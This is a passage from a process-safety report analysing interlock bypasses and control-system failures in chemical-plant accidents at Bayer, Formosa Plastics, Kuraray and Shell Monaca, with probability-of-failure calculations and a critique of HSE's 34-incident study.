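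Bypassing the interlock had worked in earlier start-ups, but it removed far more protection than necessary. The operators wanted to begin a few degrees early, and the bypass let them begin at any temperature. Engineers could have reset the interlock to 125°C if that was safe, or fitted the treater with a better heater if it was not. Nobody seems to have considered either option. The team that analysed the unit's hazards in 2005 was apparently unaware of the heater problem and assumed that the interlocks were always in service.

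Changing a safety interlock on the new control system required a password that the operators did not have. Supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass safeguards that caused trouble during start-up.

### A start-up on unfamiliar screens

Bayer replaced the treater and the unit's control system during the summer of 2008. The old system listed readings in rows, like a spreadsheet, and let an operator change several at once. The new one showed pictures of the equipment, responded more slowly and accepted one change at a time. Operators needed at least three of the five display screens to run some equipment. They had asked for overview screens, but these were not ready for the start-up.

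The new screens also used different units, showing the quantity in a vessel instead of the percentage full. Operators stuck conversion sheets to the console, but they did not yet have all the sheets they needed. One operator told investigators that "we were pretty much guessing" about the solvent ratio.

Operators already knew the new system from the neighbouring Larvin unit, where they had received four formal training sessions and practised on a simulator. Managers assumed that this experience would carry over to methomyl, which was harder to control, and they did not require comparable training for it.

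The start-up began in the week of 25 August, before the work was finished. A missing valve and a broken valve upset the balance of solvents, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. Operators opened a centrifuge that should have been full of crystals, found none, and concluded that the unit had made no methomyl. Laboratory samples showed up to 4 per cent methomyl in a liquid that normally contained 0.5 per cent, but the crew did not review the results.

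The dissolved methomyl also raised the liquid level in the centrifuges and set off their high-level trip. Operators linked this to a separate relay fault and used a supervisor's open login to bypass the trip, one of the few signs that methomyl was present. By then, the waste bound for the treater contained as much as 40 per cent methomyl.

### The runaway reaction

The crew never filled the treater with clean solvent or heated it, and the CSB could not find out who had decided to go ahead without these steps. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them usually did. The programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

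| Time on 28 August | Inside the treater | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 4:00 a.m. | Nearly empty and unheated | The board operator opens the feed valve by hand |
| 6:00 a.m. | Filling at about 1.5 gallons a minute | The night shift does not tell the day shift about the feed |
| 6:14 p.m. | About 30% full, at 60–65°C | An outside operator starts the circulation pump |
| 6:38 p.m. | Temperature starts to climb steadily | The board operator thinks the heater is working |
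| 10:21 p.m. | 51% full; circulation stops | |
| By 10:24 p.m. | 141°C and rising over three times as fast as before | |
| 10:25 p.m. | Pressure above its limit | An alarm sounds; the board operator suspects a blocked vent and switches to full cooling |
| 10:33 p.m. | The vessel bursts | Two outside operators are nearby, checking the vent |

The board operator had good reason to think the heater was causing the temperature rise. The rise was much like that in a normal start-up, and an instrument showed steam flowing to the heater. Investigators later found the steam valve closed. The instrument was wrong, and the reaction was producing all the heat.

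A programming error stopped the circulation. When the new system switched from heating to cooling, it closed the valves to both the heater and the cooler. Bayer and the CSB agreed that this made no difference, because the cooler could not have removed enough heat by then.

The new vent had not been running long enough to clog, though a blockage was also a reasonable guess because deposits had often clogged the old one. According to the newsletter Before Human Error, the treater's relief valve opened six minutes before the vessel burst. The relief system could handle only methomyl concentrations below 2 per cent, and the treater contained at least 40 per cent.

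One of the two men near the vessel died at the scene and the other died 41 days later. Officials told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. A nearby tank could hold about 37,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A steel blast mat protected the tank, which did not leak. However, the unit's detector for the chemical was out of service. Bayer's emergency staff did not know this and took the lack of a warning from it as evidence that nothing had escaped.

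Either of the bypassed interlocks would very probably have prevented the explosion. At 4 a.m. the treater was cold and nothing was circulating, so either one alone would have kept the feed valve shut. With the temperature interlock active, the crew would also have noticed that the steam valve was closed, because they would have been waiting for solvent that never warmed up.

The CSB concluded that the accident was caused by departures from the written procedure, including the bypasses. Contributing factors included poor training, an inadequate pre-start-up review and too little technical support. The CSB also found that managers were so far removed from the unit that they did not know operators were bypassing interlocks. Managers had reason to check, because after a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under an earlier owner, investigators had asked for better procedures for bypassing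 interlocks and had specifically mentioned start-ups.

### Formosa Plastics: an emergency air hose

Bayer's operators knew they were feeding the treater. The operator at Formosa probably thought he was draining water from an empty vessel.

The Illiopolis plant made PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that it kept under pressure as a liquid. After each batch, an operator washed out the empty reactor and drained the water through a valve at the bottom. An interlock held this valve shut whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 psi.

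The plant also had an emergency procedure that required operators to open the same valve under pressure. If a reaction was getting out of control, they were to connect the reactor to an empty one to give the contents more room and avoid a release to the air that the company would have to report. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, had therefore fitted air hoses with quick connectors so that an operator could disconnect the valve from its controller and open it directly with compressed air. A supervisor had to authorise this but did not have to be present.

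At about 10:30 p.m. on 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. The CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that he probably went by mistake to D310, which was in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi, so its bottom valve would not open. He probably thought the valve was faulty and connected the emergency hose. He died in the explosion, and investigators worked out what he had done from the positions of the valves and hoses.

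The interlock had worked, but the operator could not easily tell a valve held shut by an interlock from a jammed one. The panel beside the valve showed the reactor's number and the valve's position, but not whether the reactor was running. Operators did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to ask. A pressure gauge next to the valve might have stopped him from bypassing the interlock. His colleagues upstairs did not know about the bypass, and they stayed to try to relieve the pressure while about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped.

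Staff had identified the problem in a 1992 hazard review, which recommended that bypassing an interlock require a supervisor's key and a supervisor's presence. Borden did not carry out either recommendation. In February 2004 an operator used the hose on the wrong reactor and caused a smaller release. Formosa set a deadline of 1 April for a new design, but its staff could not agree on one, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline. The CSB thought that a site-wide bypass policy, combined with physical control over the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

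Locks do not help much if nobody checks the reactor before unlocking it. By 2005, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had two locks on each reactor's bottom valve, with one key for the cleaning operator and one for the control-room operator. But under company policy, the control-room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room. That May, a cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

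### Kuraray: an interlock left off after troubleshooting

In May 2018, Kuraray's operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and could not get a batch of methanol out of it because someone had left a hand valve closed. While looking for the problem, they disabled a high-pressure interlock whose functions included sending chilled liquid through a heat exchanger to cool the reactor's contents. They then continued the start-up without restoring the interlock, according to the CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022).

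At 9:01 a.m. on 19 May, the pressure passed 640 psi, the level at which the interlock should have acted. It kept rising until 10:28, when the emergency relief valve opened and blew ethylene through a horizontal pipe towards contractors, where a welding machine probably ignited it.

The bypass contributed less to this accident than to the other two. The CSB blames the horizontal pipe, since a release pointed upwards would have hurt nobody, and does not claim that the interlock would have prevented the release. The interlock might not have prevented it, because chilled liquid had already condensed ethylene into the reactor overnight and operators were raising the pressure partly by warming that liquid. More cooling at 9:01 would probably have lowered the pressure for a while, but it would also have left more liquid to boil off later.

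The operators also had a valve that could have sent much more gas to the flare, but no instructions on when to use it. They were receiving about 160 alarms an hour and trying to stay within an emissions limit. Neither of the two at the controls remembered that this reactor's relief valve opened at 740 psi, while those on the other three reactors opened at 1,150 psi.

The federal workplace-safety regulator cited Kuraray for not using its bypass procedure. A check for disabled interlocks before resuming the start-up would have found the bypassed interlock.

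### The effective probability of failure

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) normally describes equipment that is in service. To include bypasses, let f be the fraction of demands that arrive while the safeguard is bypassed. On those demands it is certain to fail. On the rest, a fraction 1 − f, it fails with its ordinary probability. Adding the two gives

effective PFD = f + (1 − f) × PFD

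| Fraction of demands during a bypass (f) | Trip with a PFD of 0.01 | Trip with a PFD of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.600 |

If 5 per cent of demands occur while a trip is bypassed, a trip that would otherwise fail once in a hundred demands fails about six times in a hundred. Making the trip ten times as reliable would only reduce this to about five in a hundred.

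The value f is a fraction of demands, not of hours, and the two fractions can differ widely. Suppose a crew bypasses a trip only during start-ups, which take up one week a year, or about 2 per cent of the time. If demands came evenly through the year, the trip's effective PFD would be about 0.03. But if 60 per cent of demands come during start-ups, it is about 0.6, and the trip fails on most demands. Bayer's temperature interlock was there mainly for start-ups, so for the crews that routinely bypassed it, f must have been close to 1.

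A substitute measure that fails with probability s changes the first term of the formula to f × s. If it fails one time in ten, the 0.06 in the example above drops to about 0.015, and the 0.6 drops to about 0.06. This holds only if the substitute does not depend on whatever caused the demand.

Even a well-run bypass reduces protection. A single 60-hour bypass, the Port Arthur limit, covers about 0.7 per cent of a year. If demands were spread evenly and nothing replaced the bypassed interlock, the bypass would raise a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 to about 0.017.

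### How common bypasses are

In 2025, inspectors from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the US offshore regulator, visited five production platforms in the Gulf, each run by a different company. BSEE (2025) found that several of them had rules for tracking bypasses but did not keep adequate records, and that the software for storing plant data was not working on several. The inspection did not establish how often interlocks are bypassed.

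Many of the bypasses were broader than the job required. A pressure transmitter may drive both a low-pressure and a high-pressure trip. During start-up, crews may need to disable only the low-pressure trip, but they commonly chose a "maintenance bypass" that disabled both. Some platforms also had a single selector that bypassed a whole group of devices. One company allowed some bypasses to last 12 hours after only a conversation between the control-room operator and the installation manager.

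In the worst case, a platform was producing with its entire safety system bypassed, and nobody there knew. During construction, while the platform was shut down, a project team had changed the control logic to disable groups of devices. The team did not change it back before production resumed.

Five platforms are too few to generalise from, and the regulator chose them for a risk-based inspection. Other data are less direct. In a survey by Sphera (2024), a company that sells safety software, only 23 per cent of organisations completed all their safety-critical maintenance on time. Late maintenance may lead to more bypasses, but the figure does not measure them.

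BSEE asked companies to log the start, end and reason of every bypass. A plant could use such a log to calculate the share of time each trip is out of service, but this equals f, the share of demands that occur during a bypass, only if demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. For a trip that crews bypass during start-ups, the time share could be far below f. A plant could estimate f better by recording how many start-ups went ahead with the trip bypassed and separately estimating how many demands come from start-ups. It could hardly measure f directly, because a trip that faces one real demand in ten years would take a century to produce ten data points.

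Logs are more useful for finding trips that crews bypass repeatedly. At Bayer, a log would have shown that crews bypassed the same temperature interlock in one start-up after another, which should have led someone to ask about the heater.

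## Shell Monaca 2025: three near-identical valves on one safety-system screen

Bayer's operators bypassed an interlock to work around a weak heater, but at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, overriding the safety system was the normal way to reopen a furnace's isolation valves after some kinds of maintenance. On 4 June 2025, an engineer doing this for the first time opened the wrong valve and then the right one. Flammable gas flowed backwards into a furnace with lit pilot flames, which exploded six minutes after the first command. Shell estimated the damage at $95 million.

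In its final report, published on 16 September 2026, the CSB criticized the screen the engineer had used and Shell's decision to rely on rules alone to guard against a known and potentially fatal hazard.

### The furnace, the quench tower and the two valves

The plant turns ethane, a component of natural gas, into ethylene for making plastics. Ethane flows through tubes in a furnace's firebox, where burners heat it until its molecules break apart, or crack. The resulting hot mixture, called cracked gas, then goes to a quench tower to be cooled. The CSB's *Formosa Point Comfort Case Study* (2006), about a plant in Texas, lists the flammable gases methane, ethane, ethylene, propane and propylene among the products of such furnaces.

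Monaca has seven furnaces. A furnace that is shut down can still receive cracked gas from the others through the quench tower unless a closed valve blocks the flow.

Cracking also leaves a solid carbon residue called coke. A large vertical pipe, the coke trap, collects it before it can travel further into the plant. Shell had not cleaned any of its coke traps since the plant opened in 2022. After inspecting one during a planned outage in late March 2025, it decided to clean all seven, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). Workers finished cleaning the trap on Furnace 5 on 3 June, when four other furnaces were already cracking ethane again.

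To make the trap safe to open, Shell had closed two motor-operated valves in series between Furnace 5 and the quench tower. Either valve alone could hold back the gas.

| Furnace-side valve | Tower-side valve | Can gas flow back into the furnace? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | No | During the cleaning |
| Closed | Open | No | The state the engineer was trying to reach |
| Open | Closed | No | After the first, mistaken command |
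| Open | Open | Yes | After the second command |

An interlock could not simply forbid the last combination, because a furnace in production needs both valves open to send its gas to the tower. The combination is dangerous when the furnace is producing no gas to push back the gas from the other furnaces.

### The return to service

The *Emergency Response Incident Report* (2025), which the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) wrote that evening, describes Furnace 5 as running only on its pilots. The next step was to open the tower-side valve. The job went to a process control engineer who specialised in the plant's control systems and had limited knowledge of the furnace process.

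The engineer sent the open command to the furnace-side valve by mistake. This did no immediate harm, since the tower-side valve was still shut. An alarm signaled that the furnace-side valve was moving, but its wording was almost the same as the other valve's alarm. The operators expected a valve to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing more. This account comes from Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the CSB's findings.

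The engineer then opened the intended valve, and cracked gas flowed back from the quench tower. The gas probably reached the flames outside the pipes through a branch line. Many cracking furnaces have one to carry the exhaust from coke removal into the firebox to burn.

About 641 pounds of gas had built up when it reached the pilots and ignited at about 2:20 p.m., according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026). The blast burst a firebox wall. Shell estimated the total release at 5,100 pounds of ethylene and combustion products. The furnace was out of service for about seven months.

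The valve that the engineer opened by mistake let no gas through by itself. For part of those six minutes, anyone who noticed the mistake could have made it harmless by leaving the second valve shut. Marcellus Drilling News' *Shell Cracker Blast* (2026) reduces the accident to the engineer's mistake.

Fifteen employees evacuated, and rescuers freed a contractor from a lift beside the furnace. Nobody had kept people away from the area, because Shell did not class the job as a start-up or an abnormal situation. The CSB counted no injuries, which was mostly luck given how close people were to the firebox when it burst. The state regulator noted one case of heat illness or similar, unrelated to the fire.

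That evening Shell's environmental manager told the state that Furnace 5 had overpressured and that the cause was unknown. The company thought benzene and butadiene might have escaped, but only as residues, since the furnace was not producing anything. The gas had come from other furnaces that were in production.

### Operating valves from a logic diagram

Furnace operators had a control panel in the plant beside the equipment. Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace design to Shell, had provided for engineered backflow protection through this panel, but Shell had not set it up for use when both isolation valves were shut. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (Hale, 2026) describes this gap as part of the CSB's findings on engineered controls. The gap also explains why the job was done from the safety-system screen.

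Without the panel, a process control engineer had to override the safety instrumented system. The engineer worked from a screen that showed the system's logic, the conditions under which each valve may open. Such diagrams are useful for checking a program or finding out why a valve will not move. To issue a command, the engineer had to switch the system into debug mode, which typically lets a specialist set a signal by hand. The people who knew the furnace therefore could not operate the valves themselves and had to rely on an engineer who did not know it well.

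The screen had several weaknesses:

- It put three valves on one diagram, mixed in with complicated logic.
- Their tags ended in 511, 512 and 513, and no clear label said which valve was which.
- The furnace-side valve was near the top and the tower-side valve near the bottom.
- When the engineer entered debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top.
- It had no confirmation step before a valve opened.

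The display's jump may have mattered most. Someone who had scrolled down to the right valve, switched modes and looked back would have seen another valve with a very similar symbol and tag. All the information on the screen was correct, unlike that given by the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. The three valves had unique tags and were drawn in separate places, but a careful reader could have told them apart only by checking the final digit of the tag and knowing what it stood for.

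The American standard for screens like this is the 2015 edition of ANSI/ISA-101.01, *Human-machine interfaces for Process Automation Systems*. According to Hale, it calls for structured displays, methods of avoiding errors, and task analyses. A task analysis, done before anyone draws the screen, sets out what the user has to do at each step and what they need to know to do it. Here it would have listed opening the tower-side valve, keeping the furnace-side valve shut, and checking the position of both. A screen drawn from that list would have needed to show the two valves in their order on the pipe, but none of the logic.

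Nobody seems to have designed a screen for this task. The engineer was using one designed for a different task, which is probably why it had no confirmation step.

### Eleven administrative controls

Administrative controls, such as procedures, training, permits and alarms that need a response, rely on people. An engineered control is equipment or logic that prevents or stops the event whether or not anybody remembers the rule. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since people have to maintain the equipment and can switch it off, as Bayer's operators did.

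Shell's hazard analysis had identified the backflow of cracked gas as a potentially fatal explosion hazard. The company believed 11 controls would prevent it, all of them administrative. If the controls had been independent and each had failed one time in ten, all 11 would have failed together once in 100 billion occasions. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell had isolated a furnace this way and brought it back 19 times before the controls failed on the twentieth.

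The controls were not independent because they all relied on staff knowing what Shell's policies required. *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell's ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the CSB's finding that employees "had not been adequately trained prior to this incident" and were unaware of the company's protocols for the operation. A person who does not know a policy exists will not follow any of the controls in it, so this was a common-cause failure even though no hardware was involved.

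The 19 successes were weak evidence that the method was safe. Suppose the chance of a serious mistake was one in 20 each time. The chance of getting through 19 returns without one is then

0.95^19 ≈ 0.38

So a method this dangerous would still have produced Shell's clean record more than a third of the time. Even with an error rate of one in ten, it would have done so about one time in seven.

Shell's hazard-analysis team considered engineered controls but decided that they would be "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". This kind of test allows a company to leave out a safeguard whose cost far exceeds its benefit, which is reasonable in principle because no plant can install every possible device. But the estimated benefit depends on how much risk the existing safeguards are assumed to have removed already.

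The team had credited two safeguards, the operators' response to a high-methane alarm and a start-up procedure. On 4 June the alarm was suppressed and the staff were not using that procedure. If the team had assumed that each would fail one time in ten, HSE's usual figure for an operator's response to an alarm, the two together would have cut the estimated risk by a factor of 100. With neither in use, an engineered control was worth 100 times as much as the estimate implied. (Shell's actual figures may have been different.)

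The cost argument also looks doubtful, because the licensor had already designed the protection. One part was a sequenced-key interlock. Typically, such an interlock traps a key in one valve's lock until that valve is in the correct position, and the operator needs the same key to open the next valve. This makes operating the valves in the wrong order physically impossible, or at least difficult. The other part was designed to close the furnace-side valve automatically when it detected the conditions for backflow. Shell had not implemented either part for a furnace isolated by both valves.

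The automatic closure would have been the more forgiving of the two, since it does not depend on anyone choosing the right valve. It would have had to start quickly, because a motor-operated valve takes time to close and the whole sequence lasted six minutes. It would also have had to keep working while the safety system was in debug mode, or the override would have disabled it too.

### How much labels could have done

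Clear labels would probably have helped a lot and cost very little. Calling the valves "furnace side" and "tower side" on the screen would have made the first mistake less likely. If the alarms had used the same names, the operators would have seen a message that contradicted what they expected, in time to stop the second command.

A confirmation step is a weaker safeguard. If it had only repeated the tag, the engineer would have been comparing near-identical numbers, and people who expect to click "yes" generally do. A message saying that the furnace-side valve was about to open with the pilots lit would have been better, but a system that could detect that combination could just as easily refuse the command.

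Labels also help only if the user understands them. "Furnace side" is useful only to someone who knows that the furnace side has to stay shut, and this engineer had limited process knowledge and was doing the job for the first time.

Recent accidents with physical equipment show how tags fail. The CSB described three of them in its *March Public Meeting* (2026):

| Site | What went wrong with the identification | Result |
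|---|---|---|
| PEMEX, Deer Park, Texas, October 2024 | Two identical pipe sections stood five feet apart, and the tag for the right one hung out of sight on a railing | Hydrogen sulphide killed two workers |
| PBF Energy, Martinez, California, February 2025 | Nobody had trained the contract workers in the refinery's tagging system | $924 million of damage |
| Olin, Freeport, Texas, May 2025 | Staff tagged a nearly identical piping system by mistake | A chlorine release seriously injured one worker |

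All three sites used tags. Even so, the CSB asked PEMEX to label its piping and asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines for marking equipment before workers open it. The CSB noted that marking standards have reduced similar incidents in healthcare and the utilities. Marking makes sense for a flange, which anyone with a spanner can unbolt, but a motor-operated valve on a safety system opens only on an electrical command, which logic can block.

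A rough calculation supports this. Shell had returned a furnace from this state 20 times in about three years, or six or seven times a year. If better labels had cut the chance of a wrong selection from one in 20 to one in 200, the plant could still have expected a wrong selection about every 30 years. Someone might notice the mistake in time to prevent an explosion. But 30 years is within the working life of a plant like this, and people near the furnace might be less lucky in another explosion.

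### Shell's changes and the CSB's recommendations

Shell has since made three changes to the way its staff reopen the valves. Operations staff can now move them from the local panel, so nobody has to ask an engineer to override the safety system. New logic stops the tower-side valve from opening if the furnace-side valve is already open by mistake. Shell has also introduced a step-by-step procedure for the job.

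The new logic would have prevented this accident because it acts while the first mistake can still be corrected. By itself, though, it covers only one order of events. If someone correctly opened the tower-side valve and then opened the furnace-side valve too early, the gas would have the same path. Another part of the start-up sequence may already guard against this.

The CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) makes two recommendations, both to Shell. The first is for an engineered control that prevents cracked gas from flowing back into a furnace "during all modes of furnace operation", which would cover either order. It refers Shell to the licensor's advice and the guidance in the IEC 61511 standard. The second is for Shell to review the hazard analysis for the whole cracking unit and find every scenario that only administrative controls address. Where such a scenario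 could kill or seriously injure someone, or do substantial damage, Shell should add an engineered control or adopt an inherently safer design that removes or reduces the hazard.

Neither recommendation mentions the screen, although the CSB had listed it as a contributing cause. This seems the right priority for the furnace valves, but it doesn't address the unit's other screens, where a wrong entry may not be dangerous enough to justify an engineered control. On 26 June 2025, 22 days after the explosion, a "control panel input error" raised the pressure in the same cracking unit and slowed its main gas compressor, according to Shell's *Malfunction Report* (2025). The upset caused flaring and visible emissions from four furnaces. Shell told the state that the upset had posed no imminent and substantial danger.

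The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, addressed the interface more directly. It issued three citations, for shortcomings in the hazard analysis, too little attention to human factors, and the lack of clear procedures for returning the valves to normal operation. It proposed a penalty of $26,480.

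## The British regulator's analysis of 34 control-system incidents

Investigations like the one at Monaca explain single accidents in detail, but designers also want to know which kinds of fault are most common. In 1995 HSE published a booklet that sorted 34 control-system incidents by the stage at which the main fault had entered the system. In 15 of them, the main fault was in the specification, the document that sets out what the system has to do. The second edition, *Out of control* (2003), kept the analysis unchanged, and engineers still quote its figures.

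### How HSE chose and sorted the incidents

To raise awareness of why control systems fail, HSE chose real incidents in which people could have prevented "obvious defects", so the 34 are not a random sample. It described 12 at length and summarised the other 22, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). The 12 include a fatal crushing, an amputation, a microwave injury, gas releases, an acid spill, a drilling rig that tilted and a radiation shield that malfunctioned. The sample therefore covers factory machines as well as process plants.

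HSE gave each incident one primary cause and listed secondary causes separately. The percentages use only the primary causes. The categories are phases in the life of a control system, and the table lists them in chronological order. The counts are calculated from HSE's percentages.

| Phase | Typical fault | Incidents | HSE's figure | 95% range if the sample had been random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
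| Specification | Nobody states correctly what the system must do, or how reliably | 15 | 44% | 29–61% |
| Design and implementation | The specification is right, but the equipment or program does something else | 5 | 15% | 6–30% |
| Installation and commissioning | Installers fit or test the equipment wrongly | 2 | 6% | 2–19% |
| Operation and maintenance | Staff misuse the system or let it decay | 5 | 15% | 6–30% |
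| Changes after commissioning | Someone modifies the system without checking the effects | 7 | 20% | 10–37% |

(Seven out of 34 is nearer 21 per cent. HSE presumably rounded it down to make the total 100.)

Trevor Kletz, a safety engineer at the chemical company ICI, described a microprocessor that was supposed to switch off all its outputs if the power failed for more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened every valve and restarted every pump. The specification was sound, so the fault was in the design and implementation.

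### The missing line of the specification

HSE did not name the plants in its cases, but two of them appear to match incidents that other writers described. One is a computer-controlled batch reactor, which Kletz wrote about in October 1981 in a newsletter, IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. (IChemE is the Institution of Chemical Engineers.)

Programmers had set the reactor's computer to respond to every fault by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. One day a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. The reactor had just received its catalyst, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water to the condenser that removed the heat. The computer therefore kept the water at its low starting flow. The operators checked the gearbox and found that the oil was fine, but by then the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve opened and discharged the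 contents into the air.

Only an oil-level signal had failed, and the computer responded exactly as programmed. The missing instruction might have been to keep increasing the cooling water if a fault occurred after the catalyst had gone in. The designers would also have needed an instruction for a fault in the cooling itself, which might have required a separate back-up.

The company had carried out a hazard study, but the team treated the computer as a black box and did not ask what it would do. Kletz recommended that the team consider each possible deviation, such as a loss of flow, a rise in temperature or a lost signal, and work out what the computer would do and what would happen next. The team should then repeat this for start-up, normal running and each later stage of a batch, because a response that is safe in one stage can be dangerous in another.

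HSE's radiation-shield case involved a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs interlocks and sequences. *BNFL fined over safety breach at Sellafield* (Wilkie, 1993) describes what appears to be the same incident, on 15 September 1991 at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England. A container of highly radioactive waste had arrived in a cell for monitoring. An interlock should have allowed only one of the cell's two shield doors to open at a time, but both had been open since maintenance work, and the container still rose out of its shielding. Anyone near the doors could have received a high dose. An operator spotted the problem on a television monitor.

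A rule that only one door may open at a time restricts the doors but not the hoist. A requirement not to raise a container unless sensors on both doors show them closed would have helped. Staff should also have been required to test the interlock after maintenance, before any container moved.

In April 1992 the site's owner, British Nuclear Fuels, found that someone had overridden the interlock on another shield door, in the building where it stored the waste. Nobody was exposed, but the nuclear inspectors prosecuted because they had already told the company to eliminate this shortcoming. Magistrates fined the company £6,000.

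Kletz later opened a chapter of his book *What Went Wrong?* with HSE's finding about specifications, and O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control* gives Kletz's own first example. A plant relied on its water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The designers had asked for a low-pressure alarm when they needed one for *no water available*, which might have meant a switch on the isolation valve.

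A weakness of the specification category is that almost any accident can be described afterwards as a requirement missing from the specification. The Sellafield incident could equally be blamed on the people who left both doors open, and it would then count under operation and maintenance.

### Are three-fifths of failures built in?

The study's best-known figure is the 59 per cent of incidents, 20 of the 34, that specification and design together account for. Hodgins (2024), in *Design and implementation of safety systems*, takes this to mean that 59 per cent of the root causes of future failures are already present when a plant first starts up. Installation and commissioning, which account for two more incidents, also come before operation, so the total should be 22 of 34, or 65 per cent.

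People have also stretched the claim. A trade-press item, *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, applied the figure only to the incidents in the booklet, but FMLink applied it to all control-system failures. The evidence for the wider claim is thin. Even if HSE had picked the 34 at random, the standard error of the 44 per cent for specification would be

√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 34) ≈ 0.085

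or 8.5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors each way, and with a correction for small samples it runs from 29 to 61 per cent. For all faults that arose before operation, the range is 48 to 79 per cent. Even the first place of specification is not secure. If specification and later changes were equally common causes, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 15 to 7 about 13 per cent of the time.

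These ranges account only for chance, and the way HSE chose its cases probably matters more. Someone looking for obvious, preventable defects will tend to pick incidents where a requirement was plainly missing, and may pass over those where a part wore out early.

Assigning each incident a single primary cause adds another uncertainty. An analyst could classify the disabled switch at Buncefield under design because it had a needless lever position, under installation because the padlock was missing, or under later changes because nobody reviewed the replacement. If a second analyst moved only four of HSE's 20 specification and design incidents into the two later phases, the share attributed to specification and design would fall from 59 to 47 per cent.

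The age of the analysis is a bigger problem for the percentages than for the lessons. HSE acknowledged in 2003 that control technology had advanced substantially, but still considered the findings and the detailed lessons "applicable and valid". This is reasonable for the lessons, because a rule that holds the cooling-water flow fixed is as dangerous in a new computer as in an old one. But the percentages depend on how many plants use software, how often companies modify it and how much work they leave to operators, all of which have changed since 1995.

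### Later counts

The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2015) covers a much larger set of 325 accidents up to the end of 2012. All of them involved the "processing" part of automation, meaning the logic, the programs, the screens and the people watching them. In 50 accidents, the problem was a missing or incomplete automatic function. In the other 275, something failed, and the ministry identified 314 root causes because one accident could have several.

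Specification and design, including programming and screen layout, made up 45 per cent of these root causes. Operation, including training, the organisation of work and maintenance, made up 46 per cent. Most of the rest were outside influences such as power cuts and bad weather. The French data therefore support HSE's finding that a large share of the causes lie in specification and design, but they do not show that these causes are the majority.

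Part of the difference comes from the categories. A missing automatic function is arguably a gap in the specification, and counting each of the 50 such accidents as one more design cause would raise the design share to about 52 per cent. But HSE would class some of the French programming errors as changes after commissioning. In July 2009, for example, a chemical plant moved to a new control system and nobody carried over the required flow of salt water to a gas scrubber. The flow stayed at its minimum, and about 2.5 kilograms of ammonia escaped.

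The bigger difference is that HSE counted whole control systems, including sensors. The ministry had studied sensor accidents separately. In the largest, heavily automated industries, specification and design accounted for at most 31 per cent of their causes, and operation for 60 to 90 per cent. Sensors sit in hot, dirty or corrosive process fluids, so maintenance matters more for them than for a computer in a cabinet. They also figured in about 3 per cent of all the industrial accidents in the ministry's database, against 1 per cent for the processing function. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives a design share of no more than about

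(3 × 31 + 1 × 52) ÷ 4 ≈ 36 per cent

This figure is rough because the two groups may overlap and the sensor percentages come only from certain industries. But it is far enough below 59 per cent to cast doubt on whether the three-fifths share holds for process plants in general.

The French sample has its own biases. Chemical plants accounted for 54 per cent of the cases, and the ministry warns that inspectors hear more about accidents at closely regulated sites. It also warns that the database records events and was not built to measure reliability, so the technical cause is sometimes unclear.

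The ministry also recorded direct causes, the faults visible when an accident begins. In 173 of the 275 accidents (63 per cent), the direct cause was an error by someone monitoring the process. About half of these people had not perceived the information they needed, and in nearly 80 per cent of those cases it was not available to them. In roughly 70 accidents, therefore, the direct cause was recorded as operator error even though the operator had no means of seeing the information.

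HSE later looked at about 100 serious incidents. Steve Shaw, one of its specialist inspectors, presented the results at a conference covered by the Society of Operations Engineers. Shaw said that every incident had more than one cause, which is a good reason not to rely on the primary causes in the earlier study. Three-quarters of the incidents were within the control of the company running the equipment. Isolating the machine, for instance by cutting its power and locking it off, could have prevented 30 per cent of those, or between a fifth and a quarter of all the incidents.

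One of Shaw's cases involved a change made after commissioning. A mixing machine emptied through a flap into a movable vessel, and it relied on a latch on the vessel and a proximity switch to detect that the vessel was in place. The company then brought in a new type of vessel that had no latch, and someone put a metal cover over the switch to keep the machine working. This caused no trouble until a supervisor looked through the flap after cleaning and knocked the cover off, and the flap closed on him. Whoever approved the new vessel should have asked how the machine would detect it.

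These counts agree that changes and poor maintenance cause serious incidents alongside bad specifications, but they do not agree on the proportions. (The NTSB's 2005 study of pipeline SCADA systems asked a different question, whether the system had made an accident worse, so its results cannot settle the matter.)

### The same life cycle in IEC 61508

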